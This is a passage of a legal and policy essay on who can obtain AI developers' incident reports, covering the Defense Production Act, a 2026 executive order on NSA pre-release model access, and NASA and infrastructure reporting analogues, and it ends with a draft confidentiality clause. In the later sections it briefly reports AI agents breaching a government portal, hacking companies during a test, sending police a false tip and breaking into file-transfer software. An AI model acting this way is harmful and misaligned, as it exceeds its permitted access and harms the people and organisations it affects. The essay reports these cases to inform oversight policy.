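Attorney-client privilege protects more. Under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), it can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation, though not the underlying facts. A developer could therefore withhold its lawyer's interview with an engineer, but not the record of when the engineer switched off an alarm.

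If a company includes its lawyers' analysis in a report to a regulator, most federal appeals courts treat the privilege over that analysis as lost against everyone else. The Ninth Circuit took this view in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even where the company had a confidentiality agreement with the government. The Eighth Circuit had allowed companies to waive privilege for one agency only, but few courts have followed it. A careful developer will therefore keep its lawyers' conclusions out of an incident report, which makes the report less informative to safety officials.

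The developer has one advantage over the people in its files because it knows about the subpoena and can pay lawyers to contest it. An engineer named in the logs may not learn of the subpoena until an FBI agent calls.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Section 705 also lets him obtain information from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, when he considers it necessary to administer the act. He may inspect books and premises, take sworn testimony and study industries that support national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

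The act has its own confidentiality rule. If a company asks for confidential treatment, or the president deems the information confidential, officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president "determines that the withholding thereof is contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks the rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

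This section is better than the state AI laws in one respect, since it carries a criminal penalty. But its exception allows disclosure for the same interest that a security agency would cite, and the president decides whether the exception applies. The section does not make clear whether passing information from one federal agency to another counts as disclosure, and it has no list of permitted recipients like the one in section 6103.

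Another provision could send investigators back to the state. Before using section 705, the government must make sure that "no adequate and authoritative data are available from any Federal or other responsible agency", a requirement Congress meant to spare companies duplicate paperwork. A developer that received a demand could argue that the government should first consult the incident report it had filed in California. That argument would do little good if the report were only a short statement, and a company concerned about confidentiality might not want it to succeed.

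In October 2023, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models' weights from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. In January 2024, the White House said that Commerce had begun using the act to compel these reports. That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

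President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that some tasks in his 2026 order on AI resemble those in the order he revoked. The revocation ended the program but did not change the statute, so a president could order similar reports again if section 705 were in force. A 2018 law set most of the act, including section 705, to expire on 30 September 2025, so a new demand would depend on a later extension.

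The program's critics doubted that a law about military production could authorize continuing reports on commercial software. Their argument was reasonable because section 705 serves the rest of the act and is not a general license to collect information. The government could answer that one of the section's express purposes is to study an industry's ability to support national defense, and that military agencies were already buying AI models. No court decided the question before the revocation.

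### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration has chosen to invite access instead. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed several agencies to design a framework under which developers let the government examine powerful models before release. The text in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out the process:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities and choose the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
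2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a particular model qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments. This would help catch technical mistakes, but it would also give more people access to sensitive information about the models.

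Because the threshold is classified, outsiders also cannot compare the federal category with the state ones. The law firm Mintz (2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois define covered models by computing power. A small model that is very good at hacking could therefore qualify for NSA review even if its developer has no duties under those state laws.

Access to a model may be more useful to an intelligence agency than a copy of an incident report, because the report describes one flaw that a model found, while an agency with the model can use it to look for more. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests as well, and warns that federal systems holding such details could attract hackers.

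Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA therefore has reasons to study a model as a potential user as well as a tester. The terms of access determine whether it may use what it learns in testing for its other work.

### The unpublished framework

The order sets conditions on the government's access, including confidentiality, security and limits on how officials may use what they see. SB 53 does not mention limits on use. But the order does not specify its use limits, and the administration has kept secret the framework that might specify them.

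Officials finished the framework around the deadline of 1 August. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who acknowledged on 3 August that the framework was unclassified but said this was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone. The nonprofit group sued four agencies on 1 September for disclosure of the framework's text, participants and legal basis. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that a first release of 132 pages was almost entirely redacted.

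The agencies then agreed in September to a narrower request but declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list they provided on 30 October, which covers 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, which the government says it derived from companies' confidential customer lists.

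The government withheld the framework, citing the public-records exemption for classified information and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The first ground is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, but the two may not conflict, because agencies can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it. As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on either ground.

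Secrecy seems less justified for the framework than for companies' files. There are good reasons to hide a model's test results or a list of customers, but it is harder to see how publishing a rule on who may read those results would help an attacker. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right have asked for the framework's text, and that smaller and open-source companies have mostly been left out of the discussions.

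### Who takes part

The White House has not published a list of the framework's members. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House discussed the framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names the first five and Google as participants. Attending a meeting does not prove that a company accepted the terms, but several had already given the government early access to models. OpenAI worked with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google said it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available before release. In June, the White House was still urging Meta to sign an agreement, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

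The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not have imposed a permit system anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support one. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the company had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access worldwide. The bureau first allowed Mythos 5 back for selected trusted partners, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. After this episode, a company may think it safer to offer the federal government access than to decline, even though no law requires it.

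### Who can enforce the terms, and who can change them

If the IRS gives a tax return to the wrong agency, the taxpayer can sue under a public statute. A developer that objects to the NSA's use of its model would be in a weaker position, because the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Protection would have to come from a separate agreement or another law.

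A signed nondisclosure agreement might qualify as a contract, and the company could seek damages if an agency broke it, but a court would be much less likely to order the agency to stop. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. But the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue directly under that act, and an agency could argue that the law authorizes it to share a file with another agency for official work.

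*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) shows the advantage of putting a confidentiality promise in a statute. Monsanto had given the government secret data about its pesticides, and officials wanted to use and disclose that data. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking of the company's property, for which the government would owe compensation, but only for data Monsanto had filed while a statute explicitly guaranteed confidentiality. A developer relying on the framework would have to show that its terms contain an equally explicit guarantee. Employees and customers whose details appear in the files could not easily make such a claim, since they are not parties to the terms and cannot read them.

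Congress has to vote in public to weaken a statutory protection. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's, and officials could revise an unpublished framework without outsiders noticing. The developer can stop participating, but it cannot take back information the government already has.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act sets the strongest published limits on voluntarily shared information. They cover technical information about cyber threats, including software flaws. Protect Democracy believes that GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for such flaws, depends on the act's legal protections. The act exempts shared information from public-records requests, preserves privilege and largely stops regulators from using the information against the lawful activities of the company that shared it. But federal agencies may use it for cybersecurity,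 to respond to serious threats and to prosecute crimes that include computer fraud, and the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence can receive it. After the act expires, the limits will still protect information shared earlier, but they won't cover newly shared information unless Congress renews the act.

In September, six companies also signed safety commitments with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes their legal status in its title. The commitments focus on independent audits and internal controls. If a company gave auditors more information to meet them, a moral commitment would not stop a prosecutor from subpoenaing the audit.

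### What Congress might add or displace

Only Congress can protect an incident report from other federal agencies and from federal courts, and it has done something similar for road safety data. States must identify dangerous roads and junctions to get federal money. They feared that accident victims would use the surveys to sue them, so Congress barred the use of that data as evidence in state and federal courts. The Supreme Court upheld the bar in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), but held that a sheriff's own accident reports remained available even if highway officials had copies. Congress could similarly protect an AI report held by a state, but the developer's logs would need a separate rule.

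The pending bills mostly concern what companies must report or test. The Congressional Research Service describes the draft Great American AI Act as setting frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing, and mentions no confidentiality rule. A proposed Kill Switch Act would require companies that use certain emergency capabilities to report to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Homeland Security is itself a security agency, so a rule against sharing the reports with other agencies would not be enough. The bill would also need to limit what the department could do with them.

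Congress could also displace the state laws. Morrison Foerster (2025) reported that in December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to seek legislation that would override state AI laws with a uniform federal policy. By early December 2026 no such law appeared to be in force. The effect on confidentiality would depend on the law's wording. If Congress ended only the duty to report, California would still hold the files it had already collected under its own rules. If Congress displaced each state AI law as a whole, the public-records exemptions might end too, leaving companies to rely on older exemptions for trade secrets.

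### One incident sought by three routes

Suppose Norwick has reported the hospital incident to California in a short statement. It has kept the logs and the note about the engineer who switched off the alarm. It also plans to let the NSA examine its next model under the federal framework. The table shows what the government would get through each route.

| | From California's OES | From Norwick | Under the framework |
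|---|---|---|---|
| Material | The short statement | The logs, the note and internal emails | The new model, and whatever else Norwick offers |
| Legal compulsion | None if OES agrees; otherwise a grand jury subpoena | A grand jury subpoena, or a Defense Production Act demand if that power is in force | None |
| Who can resist | OES, and perhaps Norwick if it finds out | Norwick | Norwick, by declining to take part |
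| Limits on later use | None in SB 53 if OES agrees; grand jury secrecy if it is subpoenaed | Grand jury secrecy, or the Defense Production Act's rule | Unpublished terms |

The NSA would probably begin by writing to OES, which could lawfully give it the statement. If OES refused, the NSA would need prosecutors who had their own criminal case. They might have one, since Executive Order 14409 also directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It would be hard to prove that Norwick's engineer intended a break-in, but a grand jury can investigate before anyone knows whether there is a crime to charge.

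Those prosecutors would have little reason to subpoena OES. They could learn much more from Norwick's logs than from a short statement, and California's confidentiality clause would not apply to the logs. Under the framework, the NSA might not need the logs. It could use the new model to attack a copy of the file-transfer software and perhaps find the same flaw, without reading anything about the hospital.

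The state's file matters more when it contains information the company does not have. Suppose a colleague of the engineer had told California's attorney general that managers ordered him to switch off the alarm. Norwick would have no copy of that warning, and the new model could not reveal it. A federal investigator would have to get it from the state or find the colleague.

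## What a stronger confidentiality clause for AI reports would say

California, New York and Illinois cannot keep their AI files from a federal grand jury, but they can bar their own officials from handing reports over voluntarily, and a stronger clause would start with that ban. Two federal programs, one for pilots and one for companies that run critical infrastructure, already use some of the rules the clause would need.

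### How NASA keeps pilots' names from their regulator

The investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing what they knew about hazards, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, because it expected people to report more if their regulator could not see who they were.

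The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or anyone else sends NASA an account of a hazard or mistake. The sender's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.
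3. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the sender with questions. It then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the people involved. NASA (2021) also removes the names of companies.
5. If a hazard is urgent, NASA promptly tells the FAA about it after removing the identities.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for these reports. A regulation also bars it from using them, "or information derived therefrom", in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA can still punish a pilot for a violation it discovers another way. But it will impose no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot has had a clean record for the past five years. AOPA says pilots often file reports to get this waiver, so confidentiality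 is only part of what makes the program work.

According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA helped design the program and has an interest in praising it, but the claim is plausible because NASA has little left to disclose after returning the strip. The legal protection is much weaker than the practical protection. The program rests on a regulation and an agreement between two agencies, which officials could change without asking Congress. Neither restrains the FBI, but an FBI subpoena could not obtain the name from NASA because NASA no longer has it.

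An AI version would suit near misses, which GovAI wants developers to report. It would not suit the hospital incident, because two patients were harmed, and under NASA's rules a comparable report would go to investigators with Norwick's name on it. The federal government created a channel for AI near misses in October 2026, but without NASA's kind of separation. Hoefer reports that companies can share near misses with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA.

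### Infrastructure files that security agencies may use

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 encourages companies to voluntarily tell CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, about weaknesses in systems such as power grids and water supplies. The U.S. Code (2024) exempts this information from public-records requests and bars anyone from using it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent.

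The program tracks copies well. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), each submission gets a tracking number that stays with it, and a database records who receives it and when someone destroys it. Every copy must carry a warning about penalties. A state agency that receives a file generally cannot pass it on without the company's written consent. The ban on use in civil cases also covers drafts and copies that the company kept, the protection that the St. Regis Paper Company wanted for its census reports.

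But the program restricts the wrong agencies for an AI law. Federal officials may use the files to prevent or disrupt terrorist threats, and prosecutors may use them to investigate any crime. The office that runs the program can include staff on loan from national security and law-enforcement agencies. Regulators may not use the files for "any collateral regulatory purpose" unless both the program's manager and the company agree. If Norwick had reported its hospital incident to this program, a safety inspector could not have used the file to order better alarms, but a prosecutor could have used it against the engineer.

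The sanctions also have gaps. A federal employee who knowingly makes an unlawful disclosure faces up to a year in prison and mandatory dismissal, but the act gives companies no right to sue. CISA must tell a company about a breach unless doing so could harm an investigation or "any other law enforcement, national security, or homeland security interest". A company might therefore never learn that a security agency had misused its file.

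### A draft clause

The draft below would replace SB 53's transmission clause. A "protected report" means an incident report, an internal-use summary or an employee's warning, along with any attachments and anything an official learns from them. The time limits are suggestions.

1. **Uses and recipients.** The office may use a protected report only to prevent, investigate or repair failures of AI models and to enforce this chapter. It may disclose a report only to the attorney general for that enforcement, to the maker or operator of a system at risk, or under the rules on court orders and emergencies.
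2. **Written requests.** An agency that wants a report must name the incident, the official who will read the report, the intended use and the reason other sources are inadequate.
3. **Court orders.** The office must refuse the request unless a judge finds, on specific facts, that the agency needs the report for that use.
4. **Emergencies.** If waiting for a judge would risk death, serious injury or the spread of a stolen model, the office may disclose what the recipient needs to stop the harm. The recipient must apply to a judge within three days or destroy what it received.
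5. **Copies.** Each recipient must agree in writing to follow these limits and apply them to every copy. No one may compel a developer to produce its own copy of a report.
6. **Log.** The office must record every request, refusal, reader and disclosure. The state auditor must inspect the log each quarter and publish the totals for each agency.
7. **Notice.** The office must notify the developer and anyone named in the report five days before a disclosure, or within five days after an emergency disclosure. A judge may postpone the notice for 90 days at a time.
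8. **Penalties.** Willful disclosure or use in breach of this section is a felony. The developer and anyone named may sue the state for their losses or a fixed minimum, whichever is greater.
9. **Deletion.** The office must delete names and technical details once the developer has repaired the failure, and within a year in any case. It may keep a summary without them.
10. **Later laws.** A later state law permits a disclosure that this section forbids only if it cites this section.

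### What the rules would fix and what they would cost

The closed list is modeled on section 6103, which names the officials who may see a tax return, and would replace SB 53's open-ended reference to "the federal government". Unlike CIPSEA, the draft allows regulatory use, so the office could still order Norwick to fix its alarms. With any closed list, though, legislators will forget someone who has a good reason to see a report. They would then have to amend the list, which could grow as long as the one in the tax law.

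The written request gives officials something they can check without deciding whether a security agency is telling the truth. The IRS was able to refuse ICE because ICE's requests lacked items the law required. But an analyst cannot name an incident she has never heard of, so if three companies suffered related break-ins, the office itself would have to notice the connection.

Requiring a judge to examine the facts avoids the weakness of the Patriot Act's education clause, under which an official's certification is enough. The judge's review would take days, and judges may not understand the technical evidence. A federal subpoena could still override the requirement, but having it might help the state contest a subpoena under *Hampers*, the ruling on Massachusetts tax records.

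A clause that covered what officials learn from a report, as the aviation rule does, would bar someone at OES from describing Norwick's software flaw to the NSA over the phone. That ban would be hard to enforce, because the NSA could claim to have found the flaw itself. Written limits on copies would bind state and local police but would also be hard to enforce against federal agencies, because nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and federal officers are largely immune from state prosecution for carrying out their duties. California could stop voluntarily sharing reports with a federal agency that broke its agreement. Only Congress could make the limits fully enforceable against federal agencies.

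The penalties would therefore mostly affect state officials, but they would still be useful because those officials decide whether a report leaves the office. The amounts need to be large enough to deter violations. LawAI points out that California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, even if the company earns more than $500 million a year. But heavy penalties could make officials afraid to issue urgent warnings, so the draft punishes only willful breaches. Unlike the tax law, the draft's right to sue has no exception for the state's good-faith mistakes, so taxpayers would sometimes pay for them.

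The log is meant to prevent a repeat of the Washington list, which took 64 years to come to light. Keeping it would take little staff time, but the log would be sensitive because it would show which companies had incidents and which agencies were interested. The auditor should publish totals for agencies and leave out the companies. The auditor would also need to be independent of OES. A new California law creates a registry of AI auditors, but the Governor describes their job as assessing AI systems, not checking what the state does with its files.

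Notice would let a developer object before a disclosure, which the people whose addresses went to ICE could not do. But notice could also alert a company under investigation. A judge could postpone the notice in such a case, whereas the infrastructure program leaves that decision to officials.

Early deletion protects against laws like the wartime repeal, which opened census records the government already held. But it would make old failures harder for the office to study. The rule is compatible with GovAI's recommendation that developers preserve data, because the company could keep the logs while the state deleted its copy. But prosecutors could then subpoena the logs from the company. Deletion also has to follow a fixed schedule and stop when a subpoena arrives, since destroying a file to keep it from a court can be a crime.

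The rule on later laws would keep a vaguely worded state statute from unintentionally allowing access to the files. It would have almost no drawbacks, but it would not bind Congress. Even in California, a court might let a later law prevail without the citation if the two laws plainly conflicted.

### A stolen model and a request for every assessment

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of Norwick's best model to a server abroad. Norwick could argue that SB 53 does not require a report, because nobody is hurt and it still has the original, but suppose it reports the theft to OES anyway. The FBI wants to find the thief, and the NSA wants to find the server before the thief makes more copies.

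The draft clause would not prevent Norwick from calling both agencies itself. If Norwick did not call, OES could use the emergency rule to give them the server's address and the time of the theft. The draft mentions the spread of a stolen model because an exception limited to death and injury might not apply, even though nobody can recall the weights once copies have spread.

OES would hold back the rest of the report, including the names of Norwick's security staff. Within three days, the agencies would have to ask a judge to let them keep what they had received. The FBI should find this easy, since it would be investigating a specific crime. To get the rest of the report, it would also have to explain why it could not obtain the same facts from Norwick. Suspecting someone at Norwick of helping the thief would be a good explanation and a good reason to postpone notice to the company.

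The agencies could use the information to find the thief and stop the model from spreading, but not to prosecute Norwick's engineer over the hospital alarm. The limit would be harder to enforce against the NSA. If the report described how the thief got in, NSA staff could remember the method and later use it against a foreign network, and California would probably never find out.

Suppose a Pentagon official asks OES for every developer's internal-use assessments from the past year to help the military plan. OES would have to refuse, even if the official's motives were good, because the request names no incident or emergency. The refusal would go into the log, where the state auditor could see it.

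The official might then send a separate request for each company, citing a real incident each time. This would take an afternoon, because there are so few large developers. Each request would look proper, so the protection would depend on judges asking why the Pentagon needed a full risk assessment to deal with the incident. The auditor might also notice the pattern. But the Pentagon could avoid this scrutiny by asking the companies directly.

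### Objections to a strong firewall

**Delay could cost lives.** Some AI incidents may be national-security emergencies, and an official who is worried about prison may hesitate to alert anyone. The emergency rule addresses most of this concern because it lets OES act before anyone goes to court. So far, the long delays have also happened before regulators were involved. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a government health-statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and that the company did not detect it until late September.

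The objection still has some force in cases that do not look like emergencies. An intelligence analyst might recognize a foreign government's methods in a report that seems routine to OES. Under the draft, she would not see the report, and the country could be less safe as a result. Legislators could reduce this risk by staffing OES with people who can recognize such signs, but they could not remove it without reopening the files to other agencies.

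**Secrecy protects companies and regulators from the public.** When Congress was drafting the infrastructure law, a House committee added protections that industry representatives had sought (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Companies also have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents quiet. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it only when a newspaper asked for comment.

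A firewall between agencies does not have to keep the public uninformed. California could keep the logs from the NSA but publish each developer's name, the harm and the type of failure once the flaw was repaired. The draft clause does not change the public-records exemption, but legislators could narrow that exemption at the same time. They should also let a legislative committee inspect the files, as Congress can under the infrastructure law, because otherwise a regulator could hide warnings it had ignored. The right to sue is harder to defend against this objection, since a rich company could use it to intimidate a small office. Limiting lawsuits to actual rather than threatened disclosures would help.

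**A large AI developer is too easy to recognize.** Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot's identity because there are many pilots, but only a few companies could have trained a leading model. Anyone who had read the news in October would know which company's model had filed 20 visa applications, even if a report left out Anthropic's name.

The draft limits what agencies may do with a report even if they know which company it came from. Removing names can still protect employees, because a large developer may have hundreds of engineers. An outside body could receive employees' warnings, ask follow-up questions and return the identifying details to them, as NASA does. Some warnings would still reveal their source, such as one about an alarm that only two people knew how to switch off.

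**Congress can repeal any protection in a crisis.** It can also override a state clause without repealing anything. Drafting can't prevent this, but it can limit what a repeal achieves. If OES had already deleted the technical details, a new law could not recover them from the state. An explicit statutory promise might also make disclosure expensive, since the company could be entitled to compensation under *Monsanto*. That would help Norwick more than its engineer, who has no trade secret to lose.

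Collecting less data is safer than adding protections for it. SB 53 already limits collection by using short reports, but officials learn little from them about how to prevent the next accident. There is now pressure for fuller records. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents, and the federal guidance that Hoefer describes calls for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and analyze the root causes of failures.

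The state could get much of the benefit by inspecting those records at the company, as Illinois's auditors will, and taking away only its findings. A company might alter its logs before an inspection, so the state would need the power to order the company to preserve them as soon as it learned of an incident. In the hospital case, OES needs to know that one engineer could switch off the alarm without anyone else's approval, but it does not need the engineer's name or a working copy of the code that broke into the file-transfer software.
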